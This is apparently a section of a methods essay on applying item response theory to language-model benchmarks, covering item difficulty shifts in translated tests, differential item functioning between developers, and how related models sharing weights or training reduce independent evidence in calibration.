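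### The same items in other languages

Translation gives a good idea of how easily rewording can change an item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated mathematics problems in eleven languages and translated MMLU in seven. It calibrates each language separately.

To put two languages on the same scale, the study used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. It then tested whether each of the other items was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the language's overall effect. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU. A shift of 1.14 logits turns a 50% chance of passing into 76% or 24%, depending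 on its direction.

Swahili was the worst case on MMLU, with 69% of items affected. The significance tests treat the roughly 100 models as independent, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower, but that assumption alone is unlikely to explain shifts of this average size.

For the mathematics problems, item difficulty carried over between languages better than discrimination did. The difficulty ranks of items in two languages correlated at about 0.5 on average, and their discrimination ranks at only 0.1. When the researchers chose the most informative half of the MMLU items in one language and used them to rank models in another, the rankings correlated with those from the full test at 0.88 under the Rasch formula, but at 0.78 under the two-parameter formula. Discrimination explains little of this gap. When the researchers chose items by the two-parameter formula's difficulties alone,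 the correlation was still only 0.80, so the Rasch difficulties themselves carried over better.

Difficulty also carried over between languages better for science and medicine than for business, the humanities and social sciences. Preference questions are probably closer to the second group. Translating "$3,000 or a car" into another language may change what the money can buy or how useful a car seems, and so change how close the choice is. To support a claim that a model is less consistent in Swahili than in English, a researcher would need anchor items that are equally hard in both languages, and these are difficult to find for preferences.

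Preference tests should also show DIF between developers. If a company trains all its models towards similar values, the models will tend to have nearly equal preferences for the two options in the same pairs. Those pairs will then be harder for its models than for equally consistent models with other values. Removing the items flagged for DIF may make the scores fairer, but it also removes the questions on which the developers' models disagree.

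### Related models as test-takers

The DIF tests above treat related models as separate test-takers. Unlike two students with the same teacher, two language models may be the same network with different settings. The 81 models in the HarmBench audit include Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, and two IBM Granite models with and without an added safety filter. Stewart and colleagues warn that models from one developer also share training methods, which may have inflated the number of flagged items.

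A cohort may contain the same model twice without anyone knowing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their API queries, two entries with different names disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than the roughly 10% on which each disagreed with its own earlier answers. The researchers suspect that both entries serve the same weights.

In the HarmBench comparison, dependence between models from the same developer can greatly reduce the amount of independent evidence. If results on an item still correlate at 0.5 within each developer after we allow for ability, OpenAI's 21 models count as only 1.9 independent ones, and Anthropic's 11 count as 1.8. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they count as 7 and 5.5. For example, if Anthropic introduced a quirk once and it carried over to all 11 models, the table would show it as 11 separate observations. The 5,000 simulated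 tables don't include this dependence, so the cutoff for flagging items was probably too low.

Models' names are an imperfect guide to how similar the models are. Luo and colleagues describe two versions of Mistral 7B that differ only in the last stage of training and have almost the same total score. On a set of questions about humorous misspellings of names, one did about 30 points better than the other when the correct answer was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. The last stage of training can apparently create or reverse a response habit. Models from different companies may also resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages or from the outputs of the same stronger model.

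*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tested how much item values depend on which models are included. Using 122 models and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of models and also left out one developer at a time. Each item's pass rate, and its correlation with the rest of the test, stayed fairly stable. This is encouraging for calibration because no single developer determines the results. The researchers add that this stability doesn't establish that the models are independent. If most developers' models share a weakness because they trained on similar data, leaving out one developer will hardly change anything. Randomly sampling individual models has a further limitation, since close relatives of an omitted model usually remain in the sample.

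For a consistency test, the designer should choose the model groups before looking at the results, screen the items for differential item functioning (DIF) between those groups, and recalculate the scores without the flagged items. Resampling should draw whole families, with models that share a base model or learned from the same teacher placed in one family. If model A appears more consistent than model B, A should stay ahead after the designer removes the flagged items and leaves each of the other families out of the calibration in turn. With only five or six families, these checks can show that a lead is fragile, but they can't give a reliable error bar for it.
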